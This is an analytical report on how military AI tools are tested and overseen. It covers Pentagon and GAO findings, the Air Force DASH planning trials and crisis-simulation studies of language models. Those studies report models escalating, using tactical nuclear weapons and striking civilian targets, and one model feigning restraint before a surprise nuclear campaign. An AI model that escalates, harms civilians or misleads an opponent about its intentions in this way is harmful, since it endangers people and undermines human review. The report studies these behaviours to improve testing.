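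The department could not test a general-purpose model within 30 days for everything a staff might ask of it. The same product may summarise intelligence, draft orders and review personnel files, and a good result on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well it will do the others. The Pentagon and the intelligence community have sought an evaluation harness, which is software that runs each model through standard tests. This would save time on testing the model itself, but the department would still need to run tests with officers. Under a more careful policy, it could release the model within 30 days for the uses it has tested and add the others later.

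The waiver power affects staff software more than major weapons. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, one of the laws behind the AI manual, stops a major weapon programme, such as a fighter aircraft, from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, and the board can't waive that requirement. A planning assistant that a headquarters subscribes to is not a major weapon and never enters production, so its tests probably rest on departmental rules, which the board can waive. Most staff software therefore has little legal protection from waivers. A separate directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover tools that the department classes as decision support.

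Congress can put a test beyond the board's reach by writing it into law, and has begun to do so. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to form a cross-functional team on AI model assessment and to develop a common assessment framework by June 2027. The section requires the department to write standards but leaves much of their content to the department. It is up to the team whether the standards will require tests of officers alongside models. The deadline falls about 17 months after the strategy, and the department could field several generations of models by then.

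The strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI". According to GAO, it defined the term as using models free from supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. Who may restrict a model's use is a serious question, but it is separate from whether the model works or whether officers catch its errors, since a model with no usage limits may still misread a fuel report. The strategy's instruction that the department use metrics to assess what new AI capabilities do for the mission could be more helpful for testing, and a catch rate would be a good candidate.

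### What GAO found in ten cases

The GAO review is the best outside look at how the department applies its principles. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected use case each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists these parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. CDAO officials counted 378 use cases across the department in February 2026 and, as EconoTimes reports, thought the true number was probably higher. GAO therefore warns that its ten cases can't show how common a problem is across the department.

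The survey also can't show whether the new strategy made oversight better or worse, because it ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, about five months before the strategy. GAO updated its summaries of the cases to March 2026, but the survey answers describe the department before it adopted the 30-day target.

| Question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six had, four had not |
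| Did the requirements for the case match the responsible-AI tenets? | Four reported that none did |
| Will the system's outputs get continuous monitoring after deployment? | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
| Has the component set up an oversight body in its guidance? | Nine had done so or begun to |
| Has it set up oversight activities in its guidance? | Seven had taken steps |

The four offices that identified no risks are arguably more worrying than the six that did, which KJZZ presents as a cause for concern. Any tool used in military operations carries some risk, and an office that has identified a risk can at least plan a test for it. Czyz points out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of the four offices may not have looked for risks yet.

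The three "don't know" answers on monitoring are harder to excuse. The AI manual requires operational testing to continue while a system is in service, so an official responsible for a system under the manual should know who will do that testing. The manual doesn't apply to generative systems, so if the system was generative, "don't know" would accurately reflect the rules. In either case, users would be relying on a tool without knowing whether anyone was checking if its accuracy had declined.

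The figures on oversight bodies look better, but naming a body in a guidance document does not show how carefully officers check a system's output. The survey collected each office's description of its own arrangements and did not plant errors to count how many users caught. A component could therefore answer every question well even if its users caught almost no errors, and officers might be careful in a component with poor paperwork.

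Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said it lacked responsible-AI tools in the classified environment, where much intelligence and planning work takes place. The Air Force complained that suppliers of proprietary models gave it too little information about the models' data and algorithms. Testers need only a model's outputs and the right answers to measure its catch rate. But unless they know what was in the training data, they can't be sure that their test cases are new to the model, as the AI manual requires for an independent test set.

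### Unfinished plans and empty posts

The department's 2022 plan contained 64 lines of effort, such as building tools and setting up processes. CDAO records showed that 29 of them, or 45 per cent, were still incomplete in April 2026. This number is a rough guide to progress because it weights every item equally. For example, one of the first items the department finished was having each component name or hire a lead for responsible AI, which is much easier than working out how to test a language model with its users.

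One reason is that few people are working on it. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that CDAO's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, or one person for every 126 known use cases, although the components do most of the work on their own systems. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during a restructuring. CDAO had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

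The small office also has two jobs that can conflict. CDAO officials told GAO that its task is to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers. Good testing may speed up adoption in the long run, since officers are more likely to use a tool that has been shown to work. In the short run, though, a test that finds a serious fault delays a launch. The independent test office doesn't have this conflict, which is another reason to regret the cuts to it.

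The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative-AI toolkit, which is one of the few efforts to cover language models and whose results the council could have spread. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that joint discussion would have helped with. Six of the ten components wanted to exchange more tools and lessons, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

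GAO recommended a charter for the council, with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and action on the office's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out two older recommendations: to specify who handles collaboration on AI, and to assign someone to identify the AI workforce, with a timeline. The department needs more staff and better meetings, but neither of the new recommendations concerns tests of operators or would require anyone to measure a catch rate.

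The department accepted both recommendations by email. KJZZ reports that it had carried out neither by 22 October, though eight days is a short time for a large bureaucracy. The staffing promise is the more doubtful of the two, because CDAO had already told the auditors that it didn't expect to hire. Agreement is also only a first step in audits of this kind. In an evaluation of how CDAO governs and acquires AI, the department's inspector general marked one recommendation "closed" after checking that CDAO had acted, and another "resolved", which means only that management had agreed to act or proposed a suitable remedy (DoD OIG, 2025).

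### Britain and NATO

Britain starts from principles similar to the American ones but puts more weight on named officials. In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence adopted five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, followed in November 2024. The first part of a JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is a directive that the ministry and the armed forces must follow, so JSP 936 is closer in force to the Pentagon's test manual than to the 2021 tenets. It also covers AI in general, without the American exception for generative models.

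Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee the policy within their own parts of the organisation. Their first joint account is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). An ethics advisory panel, which the ministry set up in 2021, gives outside advice and challenge. The advantage of the British arrangement is that an identifiable person has to answer for a system, but a senior officer who signs off a planning tool still needs test results as much as an American programme manager does.

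The ministry's principle of understanding requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. The ministry could test this by asking officers to predict which of 50 cases a tool will get wrong, then comparing their predictions with its actual errors. Officers who did no better than chance would not understand the tool well enough to oversee it, however much training they had completed. The reliability principle requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, which a test of the software alone might satisfy.

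NATO has less power to require anything, because its members buy and test most of their own equipment. In 2021 the allies agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The principle on reliability calls for well-defined use cases and for testing within them throughout a system's life. This is a strict standard, because a language model open to any request has no well-defined use case. The principle on governability calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and for the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. An officer has to notice the behaviour before using the off switch, so a test of governability should include faults that the officer has to find without a warning.

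NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a report in January 2026 on meaningful human control, the idea that a person should have real influence over what a system does as well as a formal right to approve it. The organisation conducts research and advises the allies, so its reports can inform national test rules but don't require any member to run a test.

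## The US Air Force trials of machine-written courses of action

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in which military operators and software worked on the same kinds of simulated battle problems. After the last one, it reported that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were workable, against 48 per cent of those written by people. That result comes from one tool, whose developers had carefully prepared its data, and from people working under time pressure on problems outside their training. It doesn't show that software now plans better than a military staff in general. The published results also don't show whether an officer would notice when such a tool got a plan wrong.

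### How the trials worked

The Air Force called this series of trials the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The team behind its Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, led the series with help from the Air Force Research Laboratory and the 805th Combat Training Squadron. The trials took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, which made it easier for companies and allies to join.

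Most of the operators were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight and have minutes to make a decision, compared with hours for a brigade staff. The Air Force team divides battle management into 13 functions, and each trial covered one of them. In the first two trials, developers first watched a crew fight a simulated battle with its usual tools, which gave a baseline. They then wrote software for the function, often with operators beside them suggesting changes. At the end of the two weeks, crews used the software in a final simulation.

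The figures below come from three official releases: Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). Henley works in Air Force public affairs, and all three describe early results.

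| | DASH 1 (April 2025) | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out what could be done about a target or a unit in need of help, and by when | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | Write a full course of action |
| Software teams | Four from companies, one military | Six from companies, one military | Six from companies, one military |
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
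| Speed | Average decision time of crews with software fell seven-fold | Software took under 10 seconds | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes |
| Quantity | Software produced three times as many valid solutions | Software produced 30 times as many options as people alone | No figure |
| Quality | Software errors "on par" with human error | Software accuracy "on par" with people | Best tool 97% viable and tactically valid, people 48% |

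### The first two trials

In DASH 1, a tool might have flagged a downed pilot, proposed a rescue, checked it against the rules of engagement and calculated how long the rescue would remain possible. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team, said the software responded to more than twice as many such problems as people did alone.

Practice may explain part of the seven-fold gain in speed. Crews worked through similar scenarios, first without the tools and later with them. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to take part, scheduled the baseline for 31 March and the final runs for 8 to 10 April. By then, operators who had helped the developers would have spent days thinking about this one function. If half the crews had used the tools first, the Air Force could have separated the effect of the software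 from the effect of practice.

The reported speed figures for DASH 2 differ. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. That makes the software 120 times faster per batch and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, gave a sixteen-fold speedup in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In the same article, an operator recalled a baseline of about ten minutes. Some of these figures may include the time a person took to choose from the list, while others may not.

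The number of options matters more for oversight. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. In practice the officer would look only at the top of the list. If software produces 30 times as many options as people do, with the same error rate, it also produces 30 times as many bad ones.

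One company's recommendations were valid only about 70 per cent of the time, though Ohlund estimated that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. Claude described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud. Such a plan looks complete, and a reviewer would have to know both the forecast and how the weapon finds its target to see the problem. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to account for such factors.

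### DASH 3 and its grading

In DASH 3, the tools had to combine aircraft, supporting units, routes and timing into a full plan. The problems included planning an airstrike, protecting a disabled Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. Henley's release clearly attributes the 97 per cent to the best tool and the 48 per cent to the people, though some press accounts reverse the two. The speed figures are again only roughly consistent. Ohlund said that the software was "up to 90%" faster, which would reduce 19 minutes to nearly two, but he also said that the tools needed less than one minute.

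The comparison sets the best tool against people in general. Seven teams built tools, and the release has no scores for the other six. Picking the highest of several scores also tends to overstate how good the winning tool is. If all seven tools truly produced workable plans 90 per cent of the time and graders judged 30 plans from each, there would be about a three-in-four chance that at least one tool scored 97 per cent (29 out of 30) or better. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but a headquarters that bought one of the other tools might get much worse results than the published score.

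The grading is harder to assess. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither it nor Henley names the graders, defines "viable and tactically valid", gives the number of plans or states whether the graders knew who wrote each one. Knowing the author could bias the scores either way. A grader who had spent two weeks helping a developer might want the tool to succeed, while an experienced battle manager might look harder for faults in a machine's plan.

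The 97 per cent figure also doesn't prove that developers had fixed the cloud problem from DASH 2. The simulation couldn't fully include weather in DASH 3, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that a model makes up. That is encouraging, but a plan can still send the wrong weapon even if all its facts are true.

### What the director's caveats do to the comparison

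Ohlund was careful about the result. He told Breaking Defense that the trial was meant to put people under stress and take them outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems across several domains, such as air, sea, space and cyberspace.

Time pressure lowers the human score but affects software that finishes in under a minute much less. The comparison is fair for judging who writes better plans in the middle of an air battle. We can learn little from it about a division staff with a day to plan, because the human score of 48 per cent might have been 80 with four hours. The Air Force could find out by giving crews different amounts of time. Such a test might also show that the best way to use a fast tool is to get a plan within a minute and spend the next 18 minutes checking it.

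Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems also required knowledge of other areas, such as electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. A real headquarters would usually have a specialist to ask, so the trial probably understates what a full staff can do. But this gap in knowledge is realistic for battle managers. One sergeant told DefenseScoop during DASH 2 that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, and that the tools suggested options he wouldn't have thought of. This may be the best argument for giving the software to crews with no specialist to ask.

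Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and tables of how well various missiles and jammers worked. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it, so the trial was partly a memory test. A searchable copy of the briefing might have closed some of the gap without any AI, but the trial can't show how much. A tool that can retain 20 consistent pages may do worse with a thousand pages of late and contradictory reports, although people would struggle with those too.

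People at the company behind the best tool had also spent many hours standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The "under a minute" figure excludes that time. Much of the speed advantage could disappear unless a staff could prepare the data once and keep them current automatically, rather than repeat the work each time the situation changed.

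The operators were also at a disadvantage because the unclassified site had only approximations of the networks and data they normally use. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### What DASH measured

A trial like this can test whether the machine's plan is good, whether a person can tell a good plan from a bad one, and whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The results can differ because a tool may write excellent plans that nobody can check, or mediocre ones that a good officer quickly repairs.

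DASH 3 measured the quality of the plans, though its grading had the gaps already noted. DASH 1 and 2 compared crews with and without software, so they partly measured how well crews and software worked as a team, and the seven-fold gain in DASH 1 is a team result. But the official error figures are for the software's own output, so they don't show whether crews using the tools made better final decisions than the tools would have made alone.

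None of the three trials produced a published measure of whether operators could spot a bad plan, and this doesn't seem to have been a main aim. *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026) quotes Ohlund's goals, which were to learn whether AI was ready, whether companies had usable tools, and how good the AI was. The invitation to DASH 1 included a question about how confident operators were in the team's solution, but confidence doesn't measure how often they caught bad plans. In DASH 3, one lieutenant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. She had evidently noticed that they needed work, but nobody reported how often operators found what was missing.

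The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the research laboratory, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. The data might reveal more if the Air Force published them.

The missing measure matters because human review doesn't always improve the result. Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, of which 97 are workable. A crew catches two of the three flawed plans but also rejects a tenth of the sound ones. It replaces every rejected plan with one of its own, and these are workable 48 per cent of the time, as in DASH 3. The crew ends up with about 93 workable plans, four fewer than if it had approved everything. If only 70 of the tool's plans were workable, a crew that caught and rejected plans at the same rates would raise the total to about 76. Crews could often do better by replacing a rejected plan with another of the machine's instead of writing their own, but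 they would still need to know which one was sound.

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, that a human in the loop helps create the decision, while with a human on the loop the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations and the human makes "some final decisions". Both people are in the loop in the usual sense of the terms, but the second takes no part in building the plan and depends much more on being able to judge a finished one.

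The Air Force has since moved on to longer chains of software, and in May 2026 it linked three tools from different companies, one to identify what needed attention, one to match forces to it and one to write courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain as saying the team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken. Ohlund said analysis was still under way and early trends showed faster decisions and more options. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 91 per cent of the time.

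The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026 and again collected workload data. It designed the series so that tools that pass can move to classified networks for operational use, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Before it moves a tool, the Air Force should know how well the tool's users can spot a bad plan.

### A trial that would answer the other two questions

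The Air Force could keep most of the DASH set-up, including the crews, the simulator and the tools, but it would need to change the plans that operators see and how graders score them.

Specialists with plenty of time would first write sound plans for, say, 20 problems. Testers would then make copies of these plans, each with one known fault. A copy might assign an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day, send a tanker too late to refuel the bomber, or leave out the jamming aircraft that the route requires.

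To test judgement, testers could give 60 operators an hour each to review 20 plans, two of them flawed, without saying how many were flawed. That gives 120 chances to catch a flaw. If the operators caught 80 per cent of the flaws, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, and somewhat more if a few careless operators made most of the mistakes. The testers would also count the sound plans that operators rejected. They could tell some operators that a person wrote the plan and others that software did, to see whether the label changed the verdict.

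The team needs a separate test on fresh problems. Each crew should work without aids, with the tool, and with only a searchable copy of the briefing, on different problems and in random order so that practice doesn't favour one condition. The tool would also work alone, and its top-ranked plan would count as its answer. The same graders would score every final plan, including the tool's. The tool is worth having if crews do better with it than with the searchable briefing, and the human review is worth having if crews with the tool also do better than the tool alone.

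The graders should have experience in the relevant kinds of operation and should not have helped develop the tools. At least three would independently score each plan against criteria fixed in advance, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel and whether the plan meets the commander's intent. The Air Force would publish how often the graders agreed.

In its request for proposals for DASH 3, the U.S. Air Force (2025) suggested that a hypergraph, a diagram that can link many actions at once, might be the best way to present the software's plans. A grader would immediately recognise a hypergraph as the software's work, so hiding who wrote each plan would require copying them all into the same template. The testers could check whether this worked by asking graders to guess who wrote each plan. If they guessed no better than chance, knowledge of the author can't have influenced the scores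 much.

All this would be hard to fit into the present format of two weeks spent building software beside its users. The Air Force could do it a few weeks later, with operators who had not helped to build the tools. Companies might be reluctant to have their products' mistakes counted so precisely, but the Air Force already keeps their names out of its published results.

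## Tests of language models as advisers in military crises

The graders in the US Air Force trials judged whether a plan would work, but a workable plan can still widen a war or destroy a hospital. Researchers use crisis simulations to see how often language models choose such actions. In the published simulations, models frequently escalated, and some struck civilians. But most of these models played national leaders whose choices took effect at once, so the results are a weak guide to what happens when a model drafts advice for an officer to review.

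### How a crisis simulation works

A researcher gives a language model a written scenario and a list of actions, which might range from peace talks to a missile strike. The model picks one or more actions. A program or a second model works out the consequences and adds them to the history, and the first model chooses again. After the last turn, the researcher scores the choices, for example by how far the model escalated, whether its targets were lawful, or how much its choices varied between runs.

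Escalation scoring for language models goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), Rivera and colleagues put off-the-shelf models in charge of eight nations, scored how escalation developed over time, and found that some models escalated more readily than others.

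Any escalation score depends on a judgement about how much worse one action is than another. On the scale in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), returning to the starting position scores 0, nuclear signalling 125, tactical nuclear use 450 and all-out strategic nuclear war 1,000. Averages can be misleading. A model that stays at 0 for nine turns and starts an all-out nuclear war on the tenth averages 100, while a model that engages in nuclear signalling every turn but never uses a nuclear weapon averages 125. Payne therefore also reports the highest level each model reached.

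### Civilian targets in "Red Lines and Grey Zones"

Drinkall's benchmark, from October 2025, scores legal risk instead. It consists of 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each model's runs were split evenly among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, with the rest of the scenario unchanged. In each simulation, one model plays six invented nations. One nation has just launched a surprise attack on another, and the other four have to decide how to react. On each of 14 days, every nation can send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30.

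Half of the 30 actions are strikes. Five are on military targets, five are on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five are on civilian targets: a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential area. The list describes what each strike does, so a model that picks a civilian target has not mistaken it for a military one.

Drinkall counts civilian strikes as crossing a red line, because the law of war requires attackers to direct their operations only against military objectives. Dual-use strikes are the grey zone. The law has no dual-use category, so a bridge is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A high count of dual-use strikes therefore means that many decisions would need a careful legal check, but doesn't establish that any of them was illegal.

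The benchmark also gives each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from the three deadliest clear examples in a database of conflicts from 2015 to 2024. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. (The main table and the appendix disagree about two civilian targets. The casualty records support the appendix, which gives 86 for a school and 64 for a refugee camp.)

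| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
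| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to strike a civilian target at least once in a run. The data don't show a clear difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 on this measure, and the three models differed little on dual-use targets. Region mattered less than the choice of model, although Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 chose more dual-use strikes in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

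These figures are per run. Six nations taking up to three actions a day for 14 days can take 252 actions in a run, so even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes may be as little as 1.4 per cent of its choices. Someone approving a single order would care most about that share, while someone planning a two-week campaign would care more that two runs in three included such a strike.

All three models became more dangerous as the war went on, striking civilian targets more often and causing more expected deaths per strike. These two measures are not independent. Every civilian target has a higher death toll than every dual-use one, so expected deaths per strike rise automatically when civilian strikes become more common.

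Drinkall concedes that the list of actions, half of which are strikes, may have encouraged aggression, and that the benchmark has no human baseline. The prompt also limited each nation's reasoning to fewer than 30 words a day, which is very little for a decision to launch a strike.

### Newer models as opposing leaders

In February 2026 Payne, of King's College London, published the results of a tournament between three newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. Both sides then acted simultaneously, and their actions could differ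 from what they had announced. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
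| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Strategic nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

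GPT-5.2's behaviour differed most between conditions. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign on the 19th, when its opponent was predicting a conventional attack. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame, which is good advice for anyone testing a planning tool. The evidence that the deadline caused the change is weaker, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including threats to the regime's survival and fear of a first strike. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline was the cause.

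The nuclear figures also depend on the game's rules. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it is, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a model that escalates may simply be playing well. If the rules had deducted points for destroyed cities, the models might have behaved quite differently as leaders.

### Why two staffs can receive different plans

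A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If one answer begins with "withdraw" and another with "reinforce", the rest of the two answers will differ too.

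In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, the newest from mid-2024, to advise a president on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The models answered in their own words, without a list of actions to choose from. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times, and software scored how much the answers in each of the 190 possible pairs differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones. The researchers repeated this 20 times per model. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a difference in substance because, in a calibration test, swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning produced 0.37.

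All five models gave answers that differed in substance. In one pair of answers, which scored 0.73, GPT-4 first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. In the second answer, it recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against the other side's maritime militia.

Lowering the temperature reduced the variation but did not remove it. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word, yet answers still varied when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. The abstract suggests that rewording can cause more variation than random word choice, but in the detailed results it caused about as much as a temperature of 0.2 and much less than the default of 1. Two staffs will rarely phrase a problem identically, so they could receive different plans even at a temperature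 of zero.

Variation between answers isn't necessarily a fault. Two human staffs would also write different plans, and the score measures how much answers differ, not how good they are. But an officer who reads only one draft can't tell that the next might have recommended the opposite. Asking ten times and comparing the answers would show which parts of the advice are stable, although a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Asking a narrower question also helps, since the models' answers varied less when Shrivastava and colleagues asked about a specific incident at sea.

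Chance also makes estimates from a few runs imprecise. Gemini-2.5 struck a civilian target in 5 of Drinkall's 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 34 per cent. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take a little over 200 runs, or nearly 400 if the rate were close to 50 per cent. A tester would need about 100 runs of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing one that strikes a civilian target in one run out of six from one that does so in one out of three.

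Measuring how often a model takes a rare action requires even more runs. A model that never launches a nuclear strike in 30 runs might still do so as often as one time in ten, and it takes about 300 runs without a strike to lower that limit to one in a hundred. Gemini's one deliberate nuclear war in 14 appearances in Payne's tournament is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 31 per cent.

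Repeating one prompt improves the estimate for that prompt only. A tester with time for 300 runs would usually learn more from running 30 differently worded scenarios ten times each than from running one scenario 300 times.

### From a simulated leader to a staff adviser

Drinkall's prompt makes each model the "decision authority" of its nation, and Payne's models played a president or a party leader with a matching biography. The study by Shrivastava and colleagues came closest to staff work because its models only gave advice, but nobody reviewed that advice. None of the three studies can therefore provide a catch rate, meaning the share of a model's errors that reviewers catch.

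A strike labelled "refugee camp" is among the easiest errors for a reviewer to catch, and real procedures add further checks. Drinkall cites evidence that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. Every civilian target in the benchmark exceeds that number, so the civilian-strike figures probably overstate how many such strikes would be ordered. The dual-use figures seem more relevant to a staff. All three models chose about 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per run, and a hurried officer could easily approve a strike on a railway station without asking who uses it.

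In a simulation, the model's earlier choices shape the situation it faces next, whereas in a headquarters a commander decides what to do after each recommendation. Drinkall replies that armed forces are buying systems meant to refine plans over many steps, such as Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses AI agents for planning. This is a fair reply for those systems, but Thunderforge is also supposed to have a human in the loop, and the benchmark does not include one.

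Another objection is that the set-up produces the behaviour. Models used nuclear weapons in almost every game Payne ran. In Rivera's simulations they rarely did, according to Shrivastava and colleagues. The two studies used different models, rules and scenarios, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Payne considers whether his Cold War framing primed the models. He replies that some historical grounding is useful, that each model played both sides and kept its style, and that three models given the same framing behaved very differently. His reply is a good defence of the differences he found between models, but the framing could still have raised the overall level of escalation for all three.

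Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a US–China crisis. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Shrivastava, in a paper co-written with Lamparth, says more cautiously that the models differed from the experts in their strategic tendencies and sense of appropriate aggression.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, want armed forces to limit language models to a defined set of tested tasks. By that standard, a calm performance in a simulated crisis would not qualify a model to write target lists. They also note that few models of tactics or operations, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated, which is a reason to be cautious about crisis simulations too.

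Finally, the tested models soon go out of date. Shrivastava and colleagues were using GPT-4o in 2024, Drinkall's results for it appeared in October 2025, and four months later Payne was testing GPT-5.2. Payne notes that newer versions may behave differently. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the risks will persist even in models retrained for military use, because ingrained biases are hard to remove, but did not test any such model.

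This turnover is a reason to run simulations more often. Simulations need no officers, so a test office could run each new model through the same scenarios within the Pentagon's 30-day target and compare the results with those of the model it replaces. If civilian strikes occurred in 20 of 30 runs with the new model, up from 5 with the old one, the office would have good reason to delay the release, even though neither figure predicts what a staff would do with the advice.

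## Language models that summarise intelligence

Military staffs condense what is known about the enemy before they plan, and language models now do some of that work. A summary can go wrong by adding something its sources don't contain or by leaving out something the commander needed. Researchers have mostly measured invented facts, but omissions are harder for a reviewer to find and can do more damage.

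### What a summary has to preserve

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their written analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Several of its nine analytic tradecraft standards apply directly to summaries. Analysts should describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain their main judgements are, and separate the underlying information from what they assume or conclude. They should also acknowledge significant contrary information and tell readers when two agencies disagree.

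The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and analysts must express it in fixed terms. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 and "very likely" 80 to 95. Confidence is how well the quantity and quality of the sources support the judgement. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers would confuse them. Summarising consists largely of merging sentences, so a model can easily break this rule.

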